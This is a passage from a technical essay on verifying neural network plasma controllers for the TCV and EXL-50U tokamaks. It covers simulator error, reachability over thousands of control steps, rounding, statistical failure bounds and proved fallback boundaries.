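and z settles at w/(k − γ). If k exceeds γ by 1,000 per second, FGE could be wrong about the velocity by a full metre per second and the plasma would be only a millimetre out of place. A controller can therefore track its targets well on a machine that differs considerably from its simulator. The same error could matter a great deal when a coil reaches its limit and can no longer correct it.

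The re-simulation of discharge 61400 has this weakness too. Heiß and colleagues used FGE to simulate 1.7 seconds with the controller from the experiment, and the plasma's shape and position were nearly identical to the reconstruction. But feedback was acting in both cases, and the team had set the simulated plasma's pressure and internal inductance to match the reconstruction. The coil currents, which also behaved very similarly, are more informative because they include the controller's corrections.

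The differences become visible when controllers aim for high accuracy. Tracey and colleagues compared errors in simulation with errors on TCV:

| Controller | Error measured | In FGE | On TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | Plasma outline | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated baseline | Plasma outline | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Stricter shape reward | Plasma outline | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |
| Earlier snowflake | X-point position | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
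| Stricter snowflake reward | X-point position | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

Between the two snowflake controllers, the simulated error fell by a factor of 13 and the real error by a factor of two, though the factor of two covers only the period before that plasma disrupted. Tracey and colleagues conclude that the gap between simulation and hardware is close to outweighing any further improvement in simulation. They also note that reinforcement learning is known to overfit to imperfect simulators. This is a particular concern for verification because an actor may depend on details of FGE that the real plasma doesn't share, and a proof based on FGE would include those details among its assumptions.

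The plasma outlines in the TCV column are not direct measurements, because LIUQE, an EPFL program, reconstructs them from magnetic readings. LIUQE and FGE belong to the same software suite and share many low-level functions. An error in a shared function, or in a shared description of the machine, could affect both columns without showing up in the comparison.

Engineers could estimate W from recorded discharges. Althoff (2025), in *CORA*, lists a function for this, system identification with *reachset conformance*. It enlarges the model's uncertainty until the model's reachable sets contain every recorded measurement. TCV's archive could supply the data. The resulting W would be much better founded than a guess, but it would cover only plasmas like those in the archive. Degrave and colleagues doubted that the archive was diverse enough to improve their controllers, and there is little or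 no data for new plasma shapes.

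## The 10 kHz control loop

The actor issues new voltages 10,000 times a second. Most benchmarks for closed-loop verification end after 50 commands or fewer, but a proof for TCV has to cover thousands. An uncorrected error in the plasma's height can grow by 15% between commands.

### Counting the steps

Degrave and colleagues ended most of their training runs after one second, or 10,000 control steps. The droplet runs lasted 0.2 seconds, or 2,000 steps. FGE takes five time steps per control step, so a one-second run has 50,000 FGE time steps. Tracey and colleagues report that experiments on TCV can last up to two seconds, which would be 20,000 control steps and 100,000 FGE time steps.

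| System | Control step | Duration | Number of control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking | 1 s | 40 s | 40 |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 |
| CartPole | 0.02 s | 10 s | 500 |
| TCV, droplets | 0.1 ms | 0.2 s | 2,000 |
| TCV, most 2022 controllers | 0.1 ms | 1 s | 10,000 |

CartPole is the only ARCH-COMP benchmark with more than 50 steps. The cart's position and the pole's angle each start within 0.1 of zero and must stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only after its developers cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach's results include an undecided "balancing" task that appears to be the same benchmark, and the other two tools have no listed result.

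Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency may loosen the tools' bounds and so explain the difficulty. The benchmark doesn't isolate that effect, because its specification also requires the ranges of position and angle to shrink to a hundredth of their starting width, which would be demanding at any frequency.

Computing time alone would not rule out verifying 10,000 steps. CORA verified the quadrotor's 50 steps in 33 seconds, and at that pace 10,000 steps would take less than two hours. Each step of the TCV calculation would take far longer, but the total time would still grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

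The over-approximation error can grow exponentially. If the calculated set widens by 5% per step, it is 11 times as wide after 50 steps, and a proof with a large margin might still hold. After 10,000 steps, a set that widens by only 0.1% per step is 22,000 times as wide.

### How fast the plasma moves away

Without correction, a vertical displacement grows by a factor of e^(γ × 0.0001) in one control step, where γ is the growth rate per second. For the most elongated plasma of 2022, with a growth rate of 1,400 per second, the factor is 1.15 per step and 1.2 million over 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds. For the plasma in the main experiment, with a growth rate of 150 per second, it is 1.015 per step and 4.5 over 100 steps.

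These figures assume that "1.4 kHz" means 1,400 per second, but Degrave and colleagues don't define the unit. They calculated the growth rate from the eigenvalues of the linearised simulator, where an eigenvalue λ corresponds to motion that grows as e^(λt). If they had divided the rate by 2π to convert it to cycles per second, as one does for an oscillation, the true growth rate would be about 8,800 per second.

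Other work with the same simulator supports the lower figure. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) defines the growth rate as the real part of the eigenvalue of FGE's linearised model, in s⁻¹. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) also uses the largest real eigenvalue. *Feedback stabilization of axisymmetric modes in the TCV tokamak using active coils* (Hofmann, Dutch and Favre, 1998) reported stabilising TCV plasmas with growth rates of up to 4,400 s⁻¹. A rate of 8,800 s⁻¹ would be twice that, and Degrave and colleagues would probably have mentioned it.

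CartPole is a fair comparison for this instability. Under the equations that Sasaki and colleagues give, a small tilt of the upright pole grows at a rate of about 5.4 per second, or a factor of 1.11 per control step, which is close to the 1.15 of the elongated TCV plasma. But verification tools already have difficulty with CartPole, which has only four state variables and 500 steps.

Longer control steps would not make TCV easier to analyse. At 1 kHz there would be a tenth as many steps, but the displacement would quadruple in each one. On NSTX-U, where growth rates are 30 to 120 Hz, a delay of 0.1 milliseconds noticeably affects vertical stabilisation, according to Wai and colleagues. That delay is equal to one TCV control step, and the instability in the elongated TCV plasma grew more than ten times as fast as on NSTX-U.

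A proof would also have to cover a range of growth rates. Kumar and colleagues explain that the rate depends on the plasma's internal profiles and its distance from the wall, so it can become dangerously large while the plasma's position still looks correct. The calculated growth rate also depends on the method used. Heiß and colleagues compared FGE's growth rates with those of KINX, an established stability code, for four plasmas. The results largely agreed, but KINX gave lower rates for a plasma with negative triangularity and for a fictitious double plasma.

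### A toy loop

Let x be the plasma's vertical displacement at one control step and x′ its displacement at the next. A toy version of the elongated plasma, with a simple controller, is

x′ = 1.15x + u, where u = −0.3x.

Substituting the command gives x′ = 0.85x, so the width of any set of starting displacements shrinks by 15% per step, to about a fifth of its original value after ten steps.

If a tool bounds the state and the command separately, a starting range of −1 to 1 grows to −1.45 to 1.45 in one step. After ten steps, the calculated range is 41 times as wide as the starting range and about 200 times as wide as the true range.

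With no controller, the set would have grown only fourfold. Once the calculation no longer accounts for u's dependence on x, it treats the feedback as an extra disturbance, so stronger feedback makes the bound worse. With u = −0.5x, the true set shrinks faster, to 0.65 times its size at each step, but the calculated set grows to 1.65 times its size.

The tool only has to preserve the link approximately. Suppose it can show that u equals −0.3x to within an error e. A set that extends a distance r either side of zero then extends at most 0.85r + e at the next step, so it shrinks as long as e is less than 0.15r, which is half the size of the largest command. If e is constant, r settles at e/0.15, or about 6.7e, whether the loop runs for 100 steps or 10,000. The number of steps is therefore a serious problem only when the calculated set grows.

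Keeping the link within a single step may not be enough either. In training, the actor worked from the previous step's observation, so a better toy model is

xₖ₊₁ = 1.15xₖ − 0.3xₖ₋₁.

This loop is also stable, and its slowest-decaying motion shrinks to 0.75 times its size at each step. But the tool now has to store two displacements. A box that lets each range from −1 to 1 includes the pair xₖ = 1 and xₖ₋₁ = −1, which would mean the plasma had jumped from the bottom of its range to the top in 0.1 milliseconds. If the tool stores boxes, they grow by a factor of about 1.37 per step.

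To avoid this growth, the tool has to preserve relations between steps. Akinwande and colleagues do this in CLIPPER with linear bounds that go back to the starting state. Over 10,000 steps, though, such bounds would involve 10,000 copies of the actor and the plasma model.

### One step in place of 10,000

A set of states is *invariant* if every state in it leads to a state in the set one step later, under every allowed disturbance. If an invariant set contains all the handover plasmas and no unsafe states, a proof about one step covers the whole discharge. The states where a barrier function is at or above zero form such a set. The tool must also check the plasma's motion between commands.

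Add a disturbance w to the first toy loop, so that x′ = 0.85x + w. The displacements between −s and s form an invariant set if

0.85s + w_max ≤ s,

which means that s must be at least 6.7 times the largest disturbance. If disturbances can move the plasma by up to 0.1 millimetres per step, an s of 0.67 millimetres is enough. With separate bounds on state and command, the condition becomes 1.45s + w_max ≤ s, which no positive s can meet. A one-step proof therefore depends on the link between state and command just as much as a long calculation does.

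The set also needs the right shape to be invariant. In the toy loop with delay, the square in which xₖ and xₖ₋₁ both lie between −s and s is not invariant, because from one of its corners the next displacement is 1.45s. But the combinations xₖ − 0.4xₖ₋₁ and xₖ − 0.75xₖ₋₁ are multiplied by 0.75 and 0.4 respectively at each step, so the slanted set in which both lie between −s and s is invariant.

Engineers could look for similar combinations on TCV by linearising the actor and the plasma model around one equilibrium. A tool would then have to check the full actor on the resulting set, which would be roughly 100-dimensional. The set would have to contain only limited plasmas or only diverted ones.

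The simplest discharge to try is probably a stabilisation task that Tracey and colleagues ran on TCV. Their actor took over at 0.45 seconds and held a low-elongation plasma for one second, with the target current and shape fixed.

Even in that discharge, some of the state never settles, because a tokamak's ohmic coils drive the plasma current by induction, which requires their own currents to keep changing. If nothing else drives the plasma current, the ohmic currents eventually reach their limits, so no set within those limits can be invariant forever. The proof must instead use a sequence of sets S₀, S₁, S₂, … that moves with the ohmic currents, and show that every step from Sₖ ends in Sₖ₊₁.

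Moving targets require the same change. If the target moves by a distance Δ in each step, this adds a disturbance of size Δ to the error relative to the target. Moving the plasma by 10 centimetres in 100 milliseconds would shift the target by 0.1 millimetres per step, and the toy loop's set would have to extend another 0.67 millimetres on either side. A tool could cover a whole ramp in one check by treating progress along the ramp as an extra variable. But the plasma model also changes along the ramp, since stretching a plasma raises its growth rate.

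Tracey and colleagues' actors that take the average error as an input pose another difficulty. After t steps, the newest error has a weight of 1/t in the average, so the rule for updating the average changes at every step, even when the targets are constant.

### Dividing the discharge into segments

A less demanding approach is to divide the discharge into segments. The engineers choose a set of states at each boundary between segments, and the tool proves that every trajectory starting in one set stays safe and ends in the next. With 50 control steps per segment, a one-second discharge becomes 200 problems of ordinary benchmark length. A tool can work on them in parallel, and if one proof fails, the engineers can change the sets at its two ends and leave most of the others unchanged.

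Segments also allow a set to widen temporarily. In the toy loop with delay, displacements that start in the square can reach 1.45s after one step, but every trajectory is back inside the square after five. A five-step proof can therefore succeed with a set that fails the one-step test, if the tool's bounds are tight enough and displacements of 1.45s are safe.

Each set must be wide enough to contain every state in which the previous segment could end, and narrow enough for the next proof to succeed. If each set had to be 1% wider than the last, the sets would be about seven times as wide after 200 segments. Simulations could help in choosing where to centre them. Heiß and colleagues report that the FGE simulator usually needs less than 10 milliseconds of computing for each 0.1-millisecond step, so a one-second trajectory usually takes under two minutes.

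This approach suits moving targets because each segment can have its own references, but the 200 proofs are then all different. In the main TCV experiment, at least two of the proofs would also have to cover the changes between limited and diverted plasmas.

Tracey and colleagues already use segments in training. They split the main sequence of manoeuvres into three, then ran some simulators on individual segments and others on the whole discharge. The actor reached a reward of 96 out of 100 in about 10 hours instead of 40. The starting plasma for each segment came from a program that ignores currents induced in the vessel, so it did not necessarily match the end of the previous segment. This caused no visible problem on TCV because the actor was also trained on the full discharge. But any mismatch at a join would invalidate a proof, so the set of states at each join has to include every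 vessel current that the previous segment could leave behind.

### The 50-microsecond deadline

These calculations assume the new voltages are ready on time. TCV's control computer uses half of each 100-microsecond cycle for other signal processing and logging, which leaves 50 microseconds for the actor.

Excluding the weights used only for exploration, the actor has about 261,000 parameters, and the program multiplies by nearly every one of them once per control step. To finish in 50 microseconds, it has to perform about five billion multiplications and as many additions per second. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, the parameters take up about one megabyte. Degrave and colleagues designed the actor to run within the processor's L2 cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor core. Fetching the parameters from main memory would take longer, and the time would vary more.

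The team used TensorFlow's tfcompile compiler to turn each trained actor into machine code. They chose the network's structure so that the code could use vector instructions, which perform the same operation on several numbers at once. They describe the code as "guaranteed to run within this time window", and their evidence is an automated benchmark that they ran on every compiled actor before deployment.

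A benchmark can provide good statistical evidence that the controller meets its deadline. If n independent runs all meet it, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a miss is below about 3/n per run. Three million runs take five minutes at 10 kHz, and if all met the deadline, the chance of any miss in a one-second discharge would be below about 1%. But real runs are not independent, and the computer may be busier during a discharge than in the test. TCV's control computers suspend interrupts during a discharge, which removes one source of variation.

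*Worst-case execution time analysis* would replace this estimate with a proved bound. An analysis tool reads the machine code to find every path the program could follow and the maximum number of times each loop can repeat. It then uses a model of the processor to bound the time each block of instructions takes, and the total for the slowest path is the bound for the whole program.

The actor's code is well suited to the first part of this analysis because it performs essentially the same operations whatever the measurements are. The processor is harder to model. Desktop-type processors reorder instructions and often share some memory between cores, and manufacturers do not publish every detail that affects timing. The tool must use the slowest possible timing wherever there is uncertainty, so the proved bound could exceed 50 microseconds even if no real run did.

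Any timing result, measured or proved, applies to one program on one computer. *Overview of the TCV digital real-time plasma control system and its applications* (Pesamosca, Felici and Vu, 2024) describes a major recent upgrade of the control system's hardware and software. After such a change, engineers would have to repeat the timing tests or the analysis.

A closed-loop proof could also allow for occasional missed deadlines. If the power supplies kept the old voltages for one more cycle after a miss, the miss would add one step of delay. The specification could permit a certain number of these delays, which the tool would have to include in its calculation.

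### Real numbers and compiled code

Most verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but rounding in the compiled program makes the result depend on the order of operations. In an example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), double-precision arithmetic that rounds down gives 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1.

Each unit in the actor's hidden layers adds 256 products. Vector instructions typically split such a sum into several partial sums, so the order of addition depends on the compiler and the processor. Two programs with the same weights can therefore return slightly different voltages.

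According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), rounding differences in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs from verification tools. ONNX, the file format that ARCH-COMP uses for most of its networks, does not describe the implementation in enough detail to solve this problem. The few researchers who verify networks at the implementation level usually write the implementation in C and verify it as software.

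For TCV, rounding errors would probably be small. When a program adds 256 products in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the total rounding error is at most about 0.0015% of the sum of the products' absolute values. The program may also use fast approximations of tanh and eˣ, and the bound would have to include their errors.

Without feedback, an unstable plant with a growth rate of 1,400 per second would amplify a relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, about the size of one 32-bit rounding, to 7% in 100 steps. In the first toy loop, feedback keeps the accumulated effect of errors to at most 6.7 times the largest error made in a single step.

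A closed-loop proof could therefore treat rounding as another disturbance. One calculation would show that the compiled program's voltages always stay within some small distance of the ideal actor's. The closed-loop proof would then cover the ideal actor with any voltage error up to that size. This would answer the main objection in *No Soundness in the Real World*, that a bound on the ideal network is the wrong thing to prove when a different program runs.

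LayerNorm could make the rounding bound difficult to prove. If half of its 256 inputs are 10,000 and half are 10,001, their variance is 0.25. Some programs calculate variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Both terms are close to 100 million here, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the calculated variance could easily be zero. LayerNorm would then divide by the square root of its small constant ε, and its outputs would be far too large. Subtracting the mean before squaring avoids the problem. Degrave and colleagues don't report which method the compiled actor used, or whether its first layer ever produced numbers like these.

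## Partial guarantees that are possible without a full proof

A full proof has to cover a nonlinear plasma model, every allowed plasma and thousands of control steps at once. For a weaker guarantee, engineers could prove stability close to one equilibrium, bound the failure rate in simulation, or leave the actor unverified and prove that a simpler controller can recover the plasma.

### Stability near one equilibrium

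Close to a fixed equilibrium, the linearised FGE model turns the closed loop into

x′ = Ax + Bπ(Cx).

Here x is the plant's deviation from equilibrium, x′ is that deviation one control step later, Cx is the change in the 92 readings, and π(Cx) is the resulting change in the voltages. The references are constant, so they only shift the actor's biases. The actor is then the only nonlinear part of the loop.

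Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, prove such loops stable by bounding the slopes of the neurons. Suppose a neuron's input moves by Δv from its equilibrium value and its output moves by Δw. Over a limited range of inputs, the ratio Δw/Δv lies between two numbers α and β. For a tanh centred on zero, β is 1, while α is 0.76 for inputs within ±1 and 0.33 for inputs within ±3. For an ELU within ±1, the two numbers are 0.63 and 1. In either case,

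(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0.

An optimiser then looks for a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx and a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

V(x′) − V(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

for every nonzero combination of x and Δw. In the real loop the sum is never negative, so V has to fall. The left-hand side is quadratic, so the condition requires a certain matrix to be negative definite. The entries of that matrix depend linearly on P and the weights, and standard software can solve for both. A second condition keeps the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 inside the region where the slope bounds hold. Every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid then converges to the equilibrium.

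A loop with one neuron shows why the range matters. Take the toy plasma that grows by 15% per step and give it a controller that saturates:

x′ = 1.15x − 0.3·tanh(x).

The displacement shrinks as long as tanh(x)/x is above 0.5, which holds for |x| up to about 1.9. Beyond that, the controller is too weak and the plasma escapes. A slope bound that covers all inputs would have to allow ratios close to zero. The test would then fail, because this plasma is unstable without feedback.

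The same problem limits the newer method in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026), which assumes only that every neuron's slope lies between 0 and 1. That assumption allows a network that doesn't respond to its input, so the test can succeed only if the plant is stable without the network. In the paper's spacecraft docking example, a conventional linear controller stabilises the craft and the network adds a correction, but the TCV actor runs without such a controller. An engineer could split the actor into a linear controller and a remainder, but would then have to bound the remainder near the equilibrium.

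| Test | Network | Plant states |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 2 layers of 32 neurons | 2 and 4 |
| Wang, Seiler and colleagues, full test | Up to 60 layers of 50 | 1 and 5 |
| Wang, Seiler and colleagues, reduced test | Up to 5,000 layers of 50 | 1 and 5 |
| Wang, Seiler and colleagues, docking | 2 layers of 256 | 4 |
| TCV actor | 4 layers of 256 | About 100 |

The full test keeps every neuron in the matrix, and at 80 layers it ran out of memory on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The reduced test summarises the earlier layers, so the size of its matrix depends on the last two layers and the plant but not on the network's depth. This makes it somewhat less precise. In the docking example, Wang, Seiler and colleagues bounded how strongly thrust disturbances affect the craft's motion. They proved a gain of at most 1.15 with the full test and 1.23 with the reduced test, compared with 1.79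 for the best test that treated the whole network as a single gain.

For TCV, the full matrix would have about 1,124 rows, one for each neuron and each plant state. P would add about 5,000 unknowns, but the laptop handled about 3,000 rows, so size alone might not prevent the calculation.

The slope bounds are a bigger concern. Yin and colleagues compute each neuron's input range with interval arithmetic, which could widen the ranges by a factor of up to 4,096 between the actor's first hidden layer and its last. To keep the last layer's slopes well bounded, the engineer might have to shrink the ellipsoid until it no longer contains the handover plasmas. Tighter linear bounds would reduce this widening. LayerNorm also needs separate treatment because it has no single slope.

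A failed test would not show that the loop is unstable. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) notes that deciding stability is in general NP-hard even for a network with a single neuron, so practical tests lose some precision.

Engineers describe the robustness of a linear controller by its margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response can be stronger or weaker than planned before the loop becomes unstable. For the simplified vertical motion with a growth rate of 1,400 per second and a delay of 0.2 milliseconds, feedback gains between 1,400 and about 7,000 per second keep the loop stable. A gain of 3,100 per second gives a margin of about 2.2 in both directions. At that gain, the loop would also tolerate another 0.2 milliseconds of delay, or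 two control steps.

Robust design methods optimise such margins directly. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists robust designs that have run on TCV, DIII-D and the Russian Globus-M machines. Many of these limit the H∞ norm, the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency. For a linear loop, this norm equals the gain that Wang, Seiler and colleagues bound for a neural loop. An engineer could therefore compute the norm for a robust design and the bound for the learned controller on the same linearised plasma, and see how much less robust the learned controller is, if at all. Xing and colleagues do not give the margins of the existing designs.

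Wang, Seiler and colleagues' test also proves that any two trajectories with the same inputs approach each other, wherever they start, which suits a discharge with moving targets. If this held for TCV, one simulated discharge would show where all others with the same inputs end up. But the result would hold only near one equilibrium, where the linear model is valid.

### Confidence from simulated discharges

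Simulation can cover a whole discharge with the full FGE model and the compiled actor, including LayerNorm, but the result is only a probability.

Suppose the controller fails in a fraction p of the discharges that the simulator could generate. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

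because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/N, or 0.16%. The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance and use new ones after every change to the actor, since an actor tuned until it passes a particular set of runs has not passed an independent test.

The computing time needed for 3,000 runs has fallen considerably. In 2023, Tracey and colleagues reported about 2 seconds per step on one processor core, or roughly 5 hours for 10,000 steps. The 2025 figures come from Heiß and colleagues, who used a desktop processor.

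| Simulator | One run of 10,000 control steps | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| FGE during training, 2023 | 5 hours | 15,000 core-hours |
| FGE at 10 ms per time step, 2025 | 100 seconds | 83 hours |
| The same, with five time steps per control step | 500 seconds | 17 days |
| Linearised FGE at 0.9 ms per time step, 2025 | 9 seconds | 7.5 hours |

These conditions differ, so the table does not measure how much FGE itself improved. In training, the actor tries random voltages, which gives the iterative solver worse starting guesses and pushes the plasma towards states that are barely physical. Tracey and colleagues note that simulation is faster when only evaluating a finished actor. The 2025 simulations also took one time step per control step, whereas training took five. Heiß and colleagues timed the linear model on a fictitious machine with a smaller grid.

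Even in 2023, the computation was manageable. The team trained with 1,000 simulators in parallel, and the same computers could have finished 3,000 test runs in about 15 hours. Running 3,000 real discharges on TCV, with 15 minutes of cooling after each, would take a month of continuous operation.

At 100 seconds per run, 1,000 processors could complete 3 million runs in three and a half days and support a failure rate of one in a million. That rate would apply to simulated runs, not to TCV itself. The chance of an important error in FGE becomes the larger risk long before the simulated failure rate gets that low.

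The rule also bounds an average over all plasmas, so it provides little information about rare ones. All three hidden plasma parameters fall in the top 5% of their ranges in only 1 run in 8,000. The chance that 3,000 random runs include no such plasma is 69%, so an actor that always failed on these plasmas would probably pass. An engineer who cares about them should sample them separately.

**Conformal prediction** improves on a count of failures because it also bounds how large the errors get. The engineer gives each simulated discharge a score, such as its largest shape error at any moment, and sorts the N scores. If a new discharge comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the order, so the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest score is at least k/(N + 1). With 999 runs, there is at least a 99.9% chance that a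 new discharge's error will be no larger than the largest one observed. This probability is an average over possible sets of runs, so reaching it takes fewer runs than the 3,000 behind the 95% statement.

The method relies on *exchangeability*, which means the order of the data carries no information. Nath and colleagues warn that data from feedback loops that change over time often violate this, and that other simulation-based methods need many more samples as the duration grows. Scoring each simulated discharge as a whole avoids both problems, because its 10,000 steps can depend on each other in any way.

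Conformal prediction could also use real discharges, without a plasma model. After 19 comparable discharges with the same actor, there would be a 95% probability that the error in the twentieth would not exceed the largest error so far. The 2022 team ran only one pair of comparable discharges, which would give a probability of 67%. Both probabilities assume that nothing about the machine changed between discharges.

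*Scenario* methods apply when the engineer also uses the runs to fit something, such as a box around the states at one moment of the discharge. To be confident at level 1 − β that at most a fraction ε of new runs fall outside, it is enough to have

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d)

runs, where d is the number of values fitted. A box around 100 state variables has 200 limits, so ε = 0.1% and β = 5% would take about 406,000 runs. Such a box would be a well-founded guess for the starting set of a segment in a closed-loop proof, though not a proof in itself.

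### A fallback with a proved boundary

A protection layer of the kind that Degrave and colleagues recommend would accept that the actor might fail. A monitor watches the plasma and passes control to a simpler controller when the state crosses a boundary. For this to guarantee safety, engineers have to prove two things:

- From every state in some set S, the fallback keeps the plasma safe until it has shut the discharge down.
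- As long as the monitor has not triggered, no voltages within the hardware limits can drive the plasma out of S before the fallback has taken over.

Neither statement involves the actor's weights. The proof would treat the actor as a source of arbitrary voltages, so it would also cover retrained actors. A linear fallback would be far easier to analyse than the actor.

The difficulty is time. In the simplified vertical model, let the coils push the plasma at a speed of at most U, so that

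ż = γz + u, with |u| ≤ U.

At a displacement of z_c = U/γ, the instability is as strong as the coils, and no controller can bring the plasma back from further out. Suppose that detection and switching take a time τ, and that the actor pushes outwards at full strength throughout. A plasma that starts at z₀ then reaches (z₀ + z_c)e^(γτ) − z_c. To keep this below z_c, the monitor has to trigger while

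|z₀| < z_c·(2e^(−γτ) − 1).

The right-hand side falls to zero when γτ reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. If the reaction takes longer than that, no boundary works.

| Plasma | Growth rate (per second) | Longest reaction time | Boundary for a 0.3 ms reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, most elongated in 2022 | 1,400 | 0.5 ms | 31% of z_c |
| DIII-D, upper sample value | 400 | 1.7 ms | 77% |
| TCV, main experiment | 150 | 4.6 ms | 91% |
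| ITER, upper sample value | 20 | 35 ms | 99% |

For the most elongated TCV plasma, the monitor, the switch and the power supplies would together have five control steps to respond. The real limit is probably tighter, because a coil's current takes time to respond to a new voltage. Larger machines have more time, but their power supplies may also be slower, so the 0.3 milliseconds in the last column would be optimistic for ITER.

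An engineer could gain time by limiting what the actor can do. If the actor's harmful push were at most a tenth of U, the longest reaction time would rise from (ln 2)/γ to (ln 11)/γ, or from 0.5 to 1.7 milliseconds for the most elongated TCV plasma. But proving such a limit on the push would require analysing the actor again.

The monitor receives the same noisy readings as the actor, so the boundary must also trigger the fallback early enough to allow for error in the monitor's estimate of the plasma's position. A PID fallback that starts with the wrong accumulated error can push the plasma the wrong way at first, so S has to include the controller's internal values as well as the plasma's state. For the droplets, engineers would first have to design a fallback that can hold two plasmas at once.

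An interlock that cuts the power needs no such controller and can protect the coils, but a vertically unstable plasma is lost once the feedback stops. A false alarm can also cause a real disruption, as in the TCV discharge where the protection system reacted to a planned shutdown.

Tokamak software already has a place for such a switch. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (2020) describes a control system in which a monitor classifies the state of the plasma and the actuators, and a supervisor selects which control tasks to activate. The supervisor belongs to a layer that does not depend on the particular tokamak, so a proof of its decision logic might carry over between machines, but the boundary would need a new proof for each one.

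*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) reports how CERN formally verified switching logic of this kind in the personnel access system of FAIR, a particle accelerator facility in Germany. The system keeps people out of areas exposed to the beam. It runs on a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer, and has too many possible configurations to test them all. One team wrote the requirements, another verified the program, and a third corrected it until it met them. Such a proof would establish that an interlock always acts when its trigger condition is true. It would not establish that the condition becomes true early enough to save a plasma, which depends on the physics and needs the reachability argument above.

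### The EXL-50U controller as a smaller target

EXL-50U is a spherical tokamak, a compact type with a narrow central column, run by the Chinese company ENN. In 2026, Xing and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control only the vertical position of its plasma and left the other loops to conventional controllers.

| | TCV actor | EXL-50U controller |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 92 measurements plus references | 1, the vertical position |
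| Outputs | 19 voltages | 1 voltage, from −180 to 180 V |
| Hidden layers | 4 of 256 units | 4 of 256 units |
| Control rate | 10 kHz | 10 kHz |
| Plant model | About 100 states, nonlinear | 386 states, linear, replaced every 10 ms |

The hidden layers are the same size, but the EXL-50U network is much easier to verify. With one input, one output and no memory, it is a single curve that gives a voltage for each position. Training runs ended when the plasma was 5 centimetres off target, so a tool could cut the range from −5 to 5 centimetres into 10,000 pieces and bound the voltage tightly on each. (A variant also receives the accumulated position error, which adds a second input.)

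For their conventional baseline, Xing and colleagues reduced the plant to two states, position and velocity:

Z̈ = −(p − γ)Ż + γpZ + kV.

Here γ is the growth rate, p is the decay rate of the plant's stable response, k is the strength of the coil and V is its voltage. Write the network as V = −f(Z), with the target at Z = 0, and define an energy

E = Ż²/2 + ∫₀^Z (k·f(s) − γps) ds.

Along any trajectory, E changes at the rate −(p − γ)Ż². The plasma is therefore stable if p exceeds γ and the curve satisfies k·f(Z)/Z > γp at every nonzero position in the range. The second condition involves only one curve, and current tools could very probably check it. The proof would cover all starting states whose energy is too low to carry the plasma out of the range.

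This proof would cover a heavily simplified loop. It assumes that the voltage responds instantly, whereas Xing and colleagues simulate a measurement delay of 1 millisecond (ten control steps) and a power supply that updates at 2 kHz. It also drops 384 states through balanced truncation, a reduction method with a proved error limit. From the published figures, that limit is about 12% of the peak response of the plant's stable part, for one discharge at one moment. A final fit to the plant's step response adds more error. The second theorem of Yin and colleagues can account for unmodelled behaviour of bounded size, and they allowed for 10% in their car-steering example.

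The full 386-state model is also limited because it treats the plasma as a rigid body. *Development of free-boundary equilibrium and transport solvers* found that growth rates from a rigid-body model agreed well with those from FGE for several TCV plasmas, so the simplification may be reasonable for vertical motion.

The experiments are encouraging but too few to show that the learned controller is safer than the conventional one. It kept the plasma stable in its assigned time window in more than ten discharges. In the seven that Xing and colleagues compared in detail, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, similar to the conventional controller's, and it used less voltage in all seven. By the rule for runs without failure, ten successes support only a failure rate below 26%. Vertical instability ended about 29% of an earlier series of 251 discharges under conventional control,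 but the two figures are not directly comparable because the learned controller's windows were short.

EXL-50U also has part of a fallback already, since the conventional controller takes over again when the window closes. That switch happens at a set time, but a protection layer would have to respond to the plasma's state. The return to conventional control needs its own proof. In one discharge, the learned controller held the plasma well for 100 milliseconds, then less well for another 100 as the plasma current ramped down. The plasma moved a long way after the conventional controller had resumed. The ramp-down may have been the cause, but a fallback has to work under such conditions.
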